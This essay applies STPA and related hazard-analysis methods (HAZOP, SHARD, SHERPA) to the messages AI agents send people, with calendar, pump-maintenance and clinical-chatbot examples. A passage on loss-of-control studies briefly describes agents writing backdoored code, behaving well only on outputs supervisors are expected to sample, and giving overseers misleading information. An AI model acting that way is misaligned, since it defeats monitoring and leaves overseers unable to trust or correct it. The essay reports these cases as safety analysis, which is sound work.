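# Analysing an AI Agent's Messages to People as Control Actions

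## How STPA analyses commands, and why messages are a hard case

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the ways a system could cause harm before it does so. An analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, lists the commands that pass between the parts, and works out the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method step by step for practising engineers, who work mostly on aircraft, cars and industrial plants. Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a mail server.

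Much of what an agent does is send messages, such as emails to customers, answers in a chat or recommendations for a repair. To run STPA on the agent, an analyst has to treat these messages as a kind of command. A message can have any wording, whereas textbook commands such as "brake" or "open valve" take few forms.

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that break. Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show what such methods miss. Sensors on its landing legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software registered the signal as touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft crashed even though the sensors and the software both worked as designed. STPA treats an accident like this as a failure of control, in which something issued a command that was wrong for the situation.

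### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps and begins with losses. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Losses usually include death and injury, but may also include pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. The analyst then derives hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that carries the material towards a city is not, because the plant's designers cannot control it. A hazard also has to be a state that nobody ever wants. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, even though it precedes many crashes, because an airline needs its aircraft to fly.

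Leveson and Thomas use the wheel brakes of an airliner as an example. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, which they break down into more specific hazards. The two relevant here are that the aircraft slows too little on landing (H-4.1) and that it slows down during takeoff after passing V1, the decision speed beyond which the crew is committed to taking off (H-4.3).

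In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. A controller is a person, program or organisation that issues control actions, meaning commands or other directives, to achieve some goal. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up it. In the airliner, the flight crew sits above a computer, the Brake System Control Unit, which sits above the hydraulics and the wheels. The computer's Autobrake function applies the brakes automatically on landing. Its feedback includes wheel speed and the weight on the wheels.

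Every controller also has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. The Autobrake's process model is a few stored values, such as whether the aircraft has landed. Engineers call a person's process model a mental model. Feedback updates the model, and the controller chooses its commands based on it, so a controller with a wrong model can issue a dangerous command while working exactly as designed.

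Leveson and Thomas include people who instruct other people in these diagrams, such as air traffic controllers who give clearances to pilots and managers who set priorities for their staff. An arrow from one box to another means only that a channel for instructions exists, not that the recipient will obey them.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is the one that messages put under strain. The analyst takes each control action in turn and looks for the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. Such a case is an unsafe control action, and failing to give a command counts as one. Leveson and Thomas sort the cases into four types, a scheme they call "provably complete". For the Autobrake's Brake command, they look like this:

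| Type | Example | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | The Autobrake sends no Brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it | H-4.1 |
| Provided | The Autobrake sends a Brake command during a normal takeoff | H-4.3 |
| Wrong timing or order | The Autobrake sends the Brake command too many seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 |
| Wrong duration | The Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | H-4.1 |

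Wrong duration applies only to commands that continue over time, such as steady braking. If the designers had used separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, braking that ends too soon would appear in the timing row as a stop command given too early.

Each entry has five parts. In the takeoff example, the source is the Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, the context is "during a normal takeoff", and the link to a hazard is H-4.3. The context specifies when the command is unsafe, since engineers would never build in a command that was dangerous in all circumstances. Leveson and Thomas treat "Provides Brake command resulting in a collision" as a faulty entry because it gives an outcome instead of a context. They also reject "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the context has to be the true state of affairs. The false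 belief is a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step.

Once an entry is sound, the analyst can invert it to get a rule, such as "The Autobrake must not provide the Brake command during a normal takeoff." Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, gives four templates, one for each type, with blanks for when a controller must act, when it must not, how soon it must start and how soon it must stop. He uses the same templates to write procedures for human operators.

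Some commands include a parameter. The Autobrake's command specifies how hard to brake, so even a command sent at the right moment can call for too little force, or for more force on one side, which turns the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas place both cases under "provided" and tell analysts to check whether any such parameter is insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction.

In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how a loss could occur. Some explain why an unsafe control action might happen. For instance, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The Autobrake's process model then shows the aircraft as already stopped, so the Autobrake does not send the Brake command. Other scenarios explain why a correct command might have no effect, perhaps because a failed pump has left the hydraulics without pressure or because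 the wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway.

The four types prompt the analyst to consider, for every command, problems such as lateness that might not otherwise come to mind. Safety engineers used such prompts long before STPA and call them guidewords, a name that comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the method, has a team divide a design into parts, list the properties of each part and apply every guideword to every property. "More" applied to pressure gives a pressure that is too high, and "reverse" applied to flow gives liquid running backwards. There are seven basic guidewords ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than") and four for time and sequence ("early", "late", "before"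 and "after"). A team may add its own but must settle on them before the examination starts. According to the standard, a study can be complete only if the properties cover every aspect of what the designer intended and the guidewords cover every way of departing from it.

### From a brake command to an email

A brake command has one or two parameters: how hard to brake, and perhaps how to divide the force between left and right. Force is continuous, so even here an engineer couldn't list every possible command. But because the values lie on a scale, "too little", "too much" and "wrong side" cover every way these values can be wrong, and the engineer can calculate how little force is too little.

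An email has no such scale. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. One of the agent's three tools sends email, and takes an address, a title and the content as inputs. In the paper's example, the user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, but the email reveals what the appointment is for. The agent was right to send an email, and sent it to the right people at the right time, so the harm came entirely from a detail in the content.

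Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements for this agent, the second much harder to enforce than the first. The first is that the agent promptly tells every attendee about a change. This becomes a rule about the order of tool calls, where the agent must email each attendee once after each update, and a program can enforce it without reading the emails. The second is that the email contains only essential details and nothing private that the user has not cleared. To enforce this, a person or system must first label which information is private and for whom.

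The number of possible emails gives some idea of what an analyst faces. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different texts exactly 100 tokens long, about the length of a short email, is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470.

The assumed vocabulary is fairly small. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for two openly released models, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which would raise the figure to about 10^530. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but even if grammar and good sense left the writer only three choices at each token, there would still be about 5 × 10^47 possible emails. With no limit on length, the number is infinite. Every one of these texts falls under the same entry in the STPA table, "providing causes hazard".

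The number of possible texts is hard to manage because, unlike braking forces, they have no useful order. Adding the word "not" can reverse an email's meaning, while two emails with hardly a word in common can have the same effect. It is also unclear what "excessive" or "wrong direction" would mean for a paragraph of prose. The agents that write the texts are hard to check too. As Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, an engineer can check a deterministic agent by going through every pairing of a state with an action. This doesn't work for agents built on generative models, where a slight change of input can produce a large change of output. Finding one email harmless in a test is therefore weak evidence about the next.

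Automating the table doesn't remove the problem. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which a language model drafts the STPA analysis. The software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type, and the model has to fill it with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. Every command is therefore considered under all four types, and with models from five vendors the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But this guarantees only that every slot has an entry, and a single dangerous case is enough to fill the slot for "email provided", however many others there are.

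Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on the tool itself and found, among other hazards, that it could email a report while validation errors were still unresolved. STPA handles this email as easily as a brake command because the danger depends on the state of the analysis when the email is sent. The software can block the email until the error count reaches zero or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block. The calendar agent's email has no external sign like the error count to show whether sending it is dangerous.

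### A constructed example: the pump email

In a constructed example, a water utility runs a maintenance agent that reads sensor data and emails the duty engineer. The night shift has stopped one of the pumps. Only the duty engineer can restart it, and the agent has no access to its controls. The last reading before the stop showed bearing vibration of 7.1 mm/s, down from 8.9 yesterday but still above the running limit of 4.5. Nobody has repaired anything, so a restart would bring the vibration back.

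The loss to avoid is a wrecked pump and a district without water. The hazard, H-1, is the pump running with its bearing vibration above the limit. The agent's control action is a status email to the engineer (it might also count as feedback), and the engineer's is the restart command to the pump. Between the two lies the engineer's mental model of the pump, which the email will change. The agent writes:

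> Bearing vibration is down from 8.9 mm/s yesterday to 7.1 mm/s today.

Both figures are correct, and the email reaches the right person well before the decision. An engineer who has the limit in mind will see that the pump is still more than 50% above it, but one who doesn't, working early in the morning with a reservoir running low, may think the pump is recovering and restart it.

Three of the four types are straightforward. The agent might send no email while the vibration is above the limit and the engineer is deciding. It might send one after the restart, when it is too late. Duration does not apply, because an email is a single event. The remaining type, "provided", is harder, because the obvious entry has all five parts but is useless: "The maintenance agent provides a status email while bearing vibration is above the limit [H-1]." Turned into a rule, this entry would forbid the agent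 to write when the engineer most needs to hear from it, and it would contradict the entry for "not provided".

The takeoff example did not have this difficulty, because braking during a normal takeoff is dangerous at any brake pressure. Here, the wording determines whether sending the email in the same context is dangerous or necessary. If the agent adds "The limit is 4.5 mm/s, so the pump must stay off", the email becomes a safeguard.

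Analysts could deal with this in four ways. They could keep the four standard types and write the dangerous content into the entry itself, as in "provides a status email that omits the limit". They could split the email into fields, such as recipient, reading, limit and recommendation, and check each one as they would check braking force. They could add guidewords for content, asking whether each message misleads the engineer, withholds information needed for the decision, or influences the decision by means other than relevant reasons. Or they could set the wording aside and judge the email by whether an engineer who reads it would restart the pump.

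## The view that the four standard types are enough

Keeping the four standard types takes the least work of the four options, because an analyst can reuse existing tables and rule templates. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, also support this view, writing that "there is no other category of unsafe control action". They do allow subcategories, and divide "provided" into three: contexts where the command may never be safe, where too little or too much of it is unsafe, and where its direction is unsafe.

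### Why the list is complete

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, his doctoral dissertation, put STPA into mathematical form, and the argument for completeness is easy to reconstruct from it. He writes an unsafe control action as

(SC, T, CA, Co),

where SC is the source controller, T the type, CA the control action and Co the context. T has only two possible values, Provided and Not Provided. In any context a controller either issues a command or doesn't, so nothing can fall between them.

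Timing and duration then become details of the other items. Thomas finds "too early" ambiguous, so he replaces "space station robotic arm captures space vehicle too early" with the arm capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, and an engineer then knows what to prevent. He handles duration by treating stopping as a separate command. His train door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing), so a door that stops opening too soon counts as "stop opening" provided in the wrong context. Where lateness matters within a single context, as when the doors open too slowly in an evacuation, he records it in an extra column.

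The context is a combination of conditions, each pairing a variable with a value, such as "train motion: stopped". Given the variables, a program can generate every combination of controller, command, type and context. The engineers then only have to remove the harmless ones.

The pump from the constructed example shows what this does for messages. Suppose the analyst gives the maintenance agent two control actions, recommending a restart and warning against one. Two variables matter: whether the last vibration reading was above the limit, and whether anyone has repaired the bearing since. Two commands, two types and four contexts make 16 candidates. Eight of them, such as not recommending a restart, cannot lead to H-1, the pump running with its vibration above the limit. The other eight are these:

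| Last reading | Bearing repaired since? | Agent recommends a restart | Agent gives no warning against a restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the limit | No | Can lead to H-1 | Can lead to H-1 |
| Above the limit | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Within the limit | No | Safe | Safe |
| Within the limit | Yes | Safe | Safe |

Two entries remain, one of which is "The maintenance agent recommends a restart while the last reading is above the limit and nobody has repaired the bearing [H-1]." This covers "Please restart the pump", "You're good to go" and every other way of giving the same advice. The analyst has to list only the four contexts, however many emails the agent could write. Thomas recommends this kind of abstraction for commands in general. The analyst describes a command only in enough detail to tell whether it breaks a safety rule, and adds more later if necessary.

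His mathematics also explains why the entry for a plain "status email" went wrong in the constructed example. Let HP(H, SC, CA, Co) be true when providing the command in that context causes hazard H, and HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) be true when not providing it does. A safe choice exists only if, for any two hazards H1 and H2 (which may be the same),

HP(H1, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H2, SC, CA, Co).

The check requires that no context make both sending and not sending a command dangerous. "Send a status email" fails this check while the reading is above the limit, because the email may mislead the engineer and not sending it may leave the engineer uninformed. Thomas treats such a conflict as a flaw that software can detect but engineers usually have to resolve. For the pump, they can divide the status email into a recommendation and a warning, both of which pass. A defender of the four types can therefore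 fairly blame the vague description of the command rather than the types.

STPA's record is another argument for not changing it. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the causal scenarios the other method found and many more. HAZOP has eleven standard guidewords, so a longer list of prompts is evidently not enough to find more hazards. But these studies compared whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the four types, let alone their effect when applied to prose. The summary of the results also comes from STPA's own developers.

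### The four types applied to messages

Flight testers have applied the four types to speech. *Unsafe Communication*, an appendix to a guide for flight-test teams, treats voice communication as one kind of control action and substitutes "statement" for "control action" in the four types. If someone leaves out a required statement, the aircrew can enter an unsafe condition without knowing it, or the control room can move on to the next test point unaware of a problem with the aircraft. An incorrect statement can immediately leave team members with different understandings of the situation, especially when the speaker sounds confident and the others trust them. Timing matters because tests such as weapon releases depend on actions in the right order. Duration does not apply to an email, but it does apply to radio, because holding down the transmit button too long blocks everyone else and releasing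 it too soon cuts off the message.

The appendix presents the list as a heuristic and does not report any test of it. Its examples are still convincing. Most of them concern whether, when or for how long somebody speaks, and only one, the incorrect statement, concerns what they say.

Tetteh and colleagues looked more closely at message content when they applied STPA to their own analysis tool. Several of the control actions they examined are messages to people, including flagging validation errors, reporting disagreement between models and distributing the report. One hazard they list is a false alarm. The tool compares analyses by different language models, and its original version matched items by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The resulting rule requires the tool to compare meanings. The false alarm is a misleading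 message, and it fits under "provided" without any extra guideword. However, the tool had already produced such false alarms, so the analysis may only have classified a known problem under one of the four types.

The rule against emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved is short, and it covers every report the tool could write. But the error count comes from eight automatic checks, most of which examine the report's content for problems such as vague language, overconfidence, references to unverified standards and leaks of sensitive data. The context "while validation errors are unresolved" is simple because the checks have already assessed the wording.

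The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues analysed is a similar case. Their specification requires each email to exclude data that should be kept from its recipient, and it treats information derived from private data as at least as private as its source. One rule therefore covers both a direct mention of the clinic and a hint from which a colleague could work it out. The team modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic, and used its analyser to search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks when the rules were left out, but found none when they were in force.

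That is good evidence that a single line can govern an unlimited number of emails. It is weaker evidence for the four types, because Doshi and colleagues derived their rules by asking what each stakeholder values and how the agent could harm it, rather than by working through the types. The Alloy result also assumes that the data are labelled correctly, and checking labels doesn't show whether a particular sentence reveals the secret.

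In the pump example, whether a message "recommends a restart" also depends on how somebody reads it. "Please restart the pump" is clearly a recommendation. "The reservoir will be empty by nine, and the pump is looking much better" may or may not be one, and the STPA table doesn't determine which.

### What the studies of AI loss of control put in the table

Two recent applications of STPA to AI examine loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. They might have tested this view more directly, but neither has an entry under "provided" for a message from an AI to a person.

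Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent working inside a company that develops AI. Their table lists seven control actions, five of which belong to people, including the chat commands that an engineer types to the agent. The agent's two are writing code and executing shell commands. The table does not include the agent's replies in the same chat.

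Code is at least open-ended text, so their entry for it gives some idea of how well "provided" works for such text. In that entry, the agent writes code "containing security vulnerabilities, backdoors, or other harmful content". This covers every dangerous program the agent could write, but it is nearly circular and specifies no context. A reviewer would learn little from it about what to look for beyond vulnerabilities and backdoors.

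In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyse an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots to a human officer. Lives depend on these flags, but they apply the four types only to the people who supervise the agent. These supervisors might fail to withdraw an inadequate agent, update one that needed no change, act too late, or put a withdrawn agent back into use because they wrongly believe it is safe. A flag is not a control action in this analysis because the agent and the officer are both part of the process that the supervisors control.

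"The agent does not flag a chat in which people are planning a bombing" could have been listed under "not provided", and it leads directly to the study's only hazard, an unidentified bombing threat. The analysts never considered it because of how they drew the control structure, not because the four types excluded it.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help find hazards in a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They collected 145 losses and 1,159 hazards from 20 groups of stakeholders, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Such a recommendation is a dangerous message to a person, but they too recorded it as a hazard. The control action they then examined for unsafe cases was the data scientists' decision to change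 the chatbot's language model or its prompts.

There is little direct published evidence on how well the four types work when an AI writes to a person.

### What completeness does not settle

A list of types can be complete without being useful, because any list becomes exhaustive once it has a category for everything else. A doctor could sort all patients into those who have influenza and those who don't, but this wouldn't help with a broken leg. For an agent's emails, "provided" is the category for everything else. It includes the leaked diagnosis, the missing limit and the bullying reminder, but gives an analyst no hint that any of these problems exist.

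In Thomas's formalism, Provided and Not Provided already cover every case, so timing and duration are not needed for completeness. He notes in a footnote that some methods fold "too early" and "too late" into broader categories, but that he and his colleagues found that keeping them explicit "often helps analysts consider more types of hazardous control". He gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to a subdivision of "provided". Whether messages need further prompts depends on what analysts notice, which a proof of completeness cannot show.

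The list has also changed before. Early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after Thomas's systematic procedure revealed unsafe commands that earlier analyses had missed. Defenders of the four types can point out that the discovery came from working through contexts carefully rather than from a longer list of words, although the phrase was still considered worth adding.

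Leveson and Thomas's three subcategories of "provided" are meant to give analysts more help, and for most machinery they do. Two of them cover commands that are excessive or in the wrong direction, and these fit prose badly because a paragraph has no amount or direction to measure. The third covers contexts in which the command may never be safe. The pump email doesn't belong there either, because the engineer needs an email that states the limit. A message whose danger depends on its wording therefore counts as "provided", but none of the three subcategories would help an analyst find it.

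Perhaps this is why people who adapt the list tend to reword this type. The flight-test appendix changes "providing the control action" to "providing an incorrect statement". The checklist that Hong and colleagues use covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. "Incorrect" is a better prompt than "provided" because it makes the analyst look at the content. If it means "false", though, the list loses the completeness that made the original attractive. The calendar agent's email about the appointment was accurate, and so were both figures in the pump email, so an analyst who checked only for false statements would pass both emails. If "incorrect" means "wrong for the situation", it covers both emails but is hardly more specific than "provided".

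Suppose the maintenance agent writes only "Vibration is down 20% since yesterday." This is true, since vibration fell from 8.9 to 7.1 mm/s. The message recommends nothing, so the entry about recommending a restart doesn't apply. The entry about a missing warning does apply, but it would apply equally if the agent had sent nothing, so it doesn't identify what is wrong with this message.

An analyst who sees the danger can record it under "provided": "The maintenance agent reports a fall in vibration without giving the limit while the last reading is above it [H-1]." The analyst can defend this entry against the objection that any competent engineer knows the limit. The engineer's memory is a safeguard, and Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts assume the worst case and not drop an entry because a safeguard exists. Turned into a rule, the entry correctly requires the agent to state the limit.

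This view is weak because it relies on "an analyst who sees the danger". Thomas admits that his procedure "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables". That is fairly easy for the train doors, because he derives the variables from the hazards. If the hazard is doors opening on a moving train, the analyst knows to consider whether the train is moving. The analyst can likewise derive the vibration and the limit from H-1, but not whether the email mentions the limit or how an engineer with a shrinking reservoir will interpret "down 20%".

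### Catching the message among the engineer's errors

Defenders can reasonably reply that STPA continues after the table of unsafe control actions. The engineer is also a controller, and one of the engineer's entries in that table will be "provides the restart command while the last reading is above the limit and nobody has repaired the bearing [H-1]". In the fourth step, the analyst has to explain how that could happen. An obvious explanation is that the engineer has a flawed mental model and believes the pump is recovering. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which such a flaw arises: the controller receives wrong information, receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it, doesn't get the information in time, or needs information that does not exist anywhere in the system. Here, the engineer misinterprets "down 20%", which is correct, and never receives the limit.

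They also tell analysts to trace bad information back to its source, and among the possible sources they mention sensors that report "correct but misleading information". Their example is a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked, although the aircraft is still moving. The pump email is much the same thing in prose. For this reason they aren't greatly worried about analysts who label a control action as feedback by mistake. The third step will then miss it, but the fourth will find the same scenarios. (The cases they use to illustrate this are missing and delayed signals, which are easier to catch than misleading ones.)

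The studies of AI loss of control support this to a fair degree. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general patterns. Nine of the 35 concern faulty feedback. In one, the feedback is false or fabricated. In another, it is technically accurate but measures something that only correlates with what the controller needs to know. A falling vibration reading fits this pattern fairly well. Barrett and colleagues likewise consider an agent that behaves well only on the outputs it expects its supervisors to sample. They also describe a case of missing content, in which the agent flags a chat but leaves out the reasoning, so officers act too late.

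The reply fails, however, when the recipient does nothing dangerous. When the calendar agent's email reveals the medical appointment, the harm is complete as soon as a colleague reads it, and the colleague gives no later command whose causes an analyst could investigate. The analyst has to identify such a message in the third step, as an unsafe action of the agent, or by asking a direct question about privacy like the one Doshi and colleagues asked.

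Even where the recipient does act, the fourth step can miss things. Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation in how people and machines work. With it, they identified a problem with the explanation a coding agent attaches to its code. A human reviewer reads this explanation before or alongside the code, and tends to confirm what the agent says it intended instead of judging the code independently. The closest of the 35 STPA patterns is about trust built on past performance, which is a different problem. One exploratory analysis can't show that STPA would always miss this effect, but here they found it only through FRAM, even though the explanation was plainly visible.

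Even if this reply is right, analysts who keep the four types may end up using prompts about content anyway, one step later and from the recipient's side. Barrett and colleagues, for example, ask in their fourth step whether the AI could give its supervisors "inaccurate, partial, or misleading information".

Where the prompt comes in the analysis can affect which fix results. An entry in the third step becomes a rule for the agent, such as always stating the limit. An analyst who starts from the engineer's mistaken restart may instead put the limit on the restart screen. That would protect the pump against any email that omits the limit, including ones nobody had thought of, but would give the developers no reason to change how the agent writes.

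## The view that messages should be split into fields

On this view, the analyst splits each message into fields, which are separate items of information that each take a known kind of value, and looks for ways each field could be wrong. Some of an email's contents, such as the recipient's address, a reported reading or a quoted limit, are as easy to check as a braking force, which an engineer can check because it is a number on a scale. Several narrower entries then replace the single entry "provides a status email". Safety engineers were analysing messages this way long before AI agents existed, and one researcher has tried it on chatbots that talk to patients.

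### Guidewords for the parts of a message

HAZOP already examines the parts of a design, and its three basic guidewords about composition apply best to messages. "As well as" means that everything intended happens, but with something added, as when the calendar agent's email gave the new meeting time and also the reason for the change. "Part of" means that only some of what was intended happens, as when the pump email gave the readings without the limit. "Other than" means that something quite different happens instead.

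*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots that work close to people. The analyst first draws the messages between a person and a robot, in order, as sequence diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software designs). A message can be a spoken instruction or the push of a patient's hands on the handles of a robotic walking frame. Each message has five attributes: its place in the order, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition for sending it, and its arguments, which are the data it carries. Each attribute has its own guidewords. The six for arguments cover data that are missing, too high, too low, accompanied by unexpected extras, incomplete, or of a type or number that the receiver does not expect.

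This makes 29 pairs of attribute and guideword for every message, but the work was manageable. Across three robot projects, Guiochet's analysts considered 4,269 deviations in messages and made recommendations about 395 of them. Each study took one person less than half a month. In one project, on a factory robot, the analyst set "part of" aside because the diagrams did not show the parts of a message. An analyst therefore can't use this guideword to find a missing limit until somebody has listed the message's fields.

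Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed a shorter list for software, called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). It treats each transmission of information as a service that can fail in five ways. The information may never arrive (omission), arrive when there should be none (commission), arrive too early or too late, or be wrong (value). SHARD therefore already separates a message that should not exist from one with the wrong content, while STPA puts both under "provided".

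Pumfrey at first divided the guideword "value" further, into errors that the receiving system can detect and errors that it can't. The possible errors depended on the type of data. A number with a known range could be out of range, which a program can detect, or within range but incorrect, which it can't. A yes/no signal could be stuck at either value. The guideword was useful because the data type limited what could go wrong.

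SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) does something similar for human tasks. The analyst classes each step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication, and then considers only the errors listed for that class. The version in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of an operation to open a patient's airway, lists ten errors for actions and three for communication: the person passes on none of the information, only some of it, or the wrong information. The steps it classes as communication include the handover to the bedside nurse. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, the example is a surgical checklist, where anyone can tell whether the communication was incomplete because each item is in effect a field.

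The table shows how the lists divide up what STPA calls "provided".

| Problem with the message | STPA | HAZOP-UML | SHARD | SHERPA (communication) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody sends it | Not provided | No | Omission | Not communicated |
| There should be no message | Provided | Other than | Commission | None |
| It comes at the wrong time | Wrong timing or order | Early, late, before, after | Early, late | None |
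| It contains a wrong value | Provided | More, less, other than | Value | Wrong information |
| It lacks something | Provided | No, part of | Value | Incomplete |
| It contains something extra | Provided | As well as | Value | None |

HAZOP-UML makes the finest distinctions about content, and it is the only one of the four with a prompt for the leaked diagnosis.

### An insulin dose in the wrong units

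Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, is the most detailed trial of these methods on conversational software. Aftab applies HAZOP-UML to a prototype and SHARD to a system that hospitals already use. Guiochet was one of Aftab's supervisors, so the thesis is not an independent test of HAZOP-UML. Aftab names STPA as an alternative, but considers many of the established methods a poor fit for systems with complex human-computer interaction.

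The prototype is a text chatbot for people with gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that develops during pregnancy. It asks for the patient's weight and trimester and replies with a total daily dose of insulin:

dose in units = weight in kg × k,

where k is 0.7 in the first trimester, 0.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third.

A language-understanding model first sorts what the patient types into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "giving a weight". It then extracts the necessary values, known as slots, such as "70". An ordinary program does the multiplication and puts the result into a reply template, a prewritten sentence with a blank for the dose. The developers have already split the conversation into fields, so the analyst can apply the guidewords directly to those fields.

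"Less", applied to the weight, describes the chatbot reading 70 as 7. "As well as" covers a patient who mentions being tired while stating a weight. The chatbot takes this for a new request and loses track of the calculation. "More", applied to the trimester, describes a stage of pregnancy later than the true one. "Other than" covers the worst case, in which the patient answers in pounds and the chatbot assumes kilograms.

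Aftab's example is a weight of 154 pounds, which is about 70 kg. In the third trimester, the correct dose is

70 × 0.9 = 63 units,

but a chatbot that takes the figure as kilograms calculates

154 × 0.9 = 138.6 units.

The patient would receive 2.2 times the right dose. Aftab rates the error as catastrophic because an overdose that large can cause severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

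Pumfrey's distinction between detectable and undetectable values explains why the unit error is harder to stop than the missing zero. No adult weighs 7 kg, so a simple range check would reject that figure, but it would have to accept 154 kg because some patients do weigh that much. Aftab therefore requires the chatbot to ask for the weight in kilograms, repeat each value and wait for the patient to confirm it. The confirmation would have to include the unit, since a patient who thinks in pounds will agree that her weight is 154.

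Aftab believes that a less formal analysis might have overlooked the unit error. That is plausible, but the thesis includes no comparison with one, and confusion over units is common enough that an experienced engineer might think of it without the guidewords. Four of the six guideword deviations that Aftab sets out in detail concern what the patient writes to the chatbot. The other two are that the chatbot's reply gives no dose and that it gives the wrong dose. Those two are nearly enough to analyse this chatbot's replies, because the dose is the only part that varies.

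### Hinata, a follow-up agent for cataract patients

Hinata is the thesis's pseudonym for a voice agent used by several NHS trusts in England. It phones patients after cataract surgery, confirms who they are and asks about five symptoms: redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights. It then decides whether the patient should return to the hospital for a review. Clinical staff check calls in which the software had low confidence and a routine sample of the others.

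Aftab drew diagrams of how information moves through Hinata and applied the five SHARD guidewords to each flow, working backwards from the output. The published tables cover 14 flows, from the transcription of the patient's speech to a supervisor's entries on a dashboard. They list 35 deviations, 17 of which are wrong values. For instance, the software may misclassify an answer about a symptom because it was trained on too few examples, and the automatic decision on referral will then be wrong. A supervisor may also fill in the form before the call is over.

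These deviations lead to four hazards:

- Under-referral, in which Hinata does not send back a patient who has a warning symptom
- Over-referral, in which it sends back a patient who has none
- Late referral
- Misidentification of the patient

In workshops, developers and clinicians rated all four as unlikely. They rated all but over-referral as major in severity, since a patient can lose much of their sight if a retinal detachment is missed. Most of the failures that could lead to a hazard began where the software turned the patient's words into intents and slots.

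Three people evaluated the results, one who had helped design the system and two clinicians who knew the follow-up pathway. They saw the hazards, safety requirements and safety argument in two interviews of about 40 and 30 minutes, and agreed that the hazards were realistic. Aftab analysed the transcripts without a second coder and describes the themes as indicative. The evaluators' agreement that four broad hazards are realistic is also weak evidence that the guidewords are useful, because anyone who runs such a service could probably have named under-referral and over-referral without using guidewords.

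The part of the thesis most relevant to an agent's outgoing messages is an appendix table on response generation, the step at which Hinata produces its next sentence. The table lists "no response" for omission, "delayed response" for late, and "incorrect response generated" for value, with the effect that Hinata produces an unexpected response. Aftab marks commission and early as not applicable.

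The entry for commission is surprising, because elsewhere in the thesis Aftab illustrates that guideword with an AI that gives an unnecessary or out-of-context response. The entry makes more sense for a system that speaks only at points set by its script. An agent that can decide to email an engineer at four in the morning isn't limited in this way, so commission would need an entry of its own.

The value row is as broad as "provided" in STPA. A separate table on the reply templates adds one specific case, an unnatural or ambiguous template that the patient may misunderstand. Aftab therefore requires replies to be grammatically correct and clinically unambiguous. The broad entry does little harm here because a clinician can read every template in advance and judge whether it meets that requirement.

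### Splitting orders, and labelling the data behind an email

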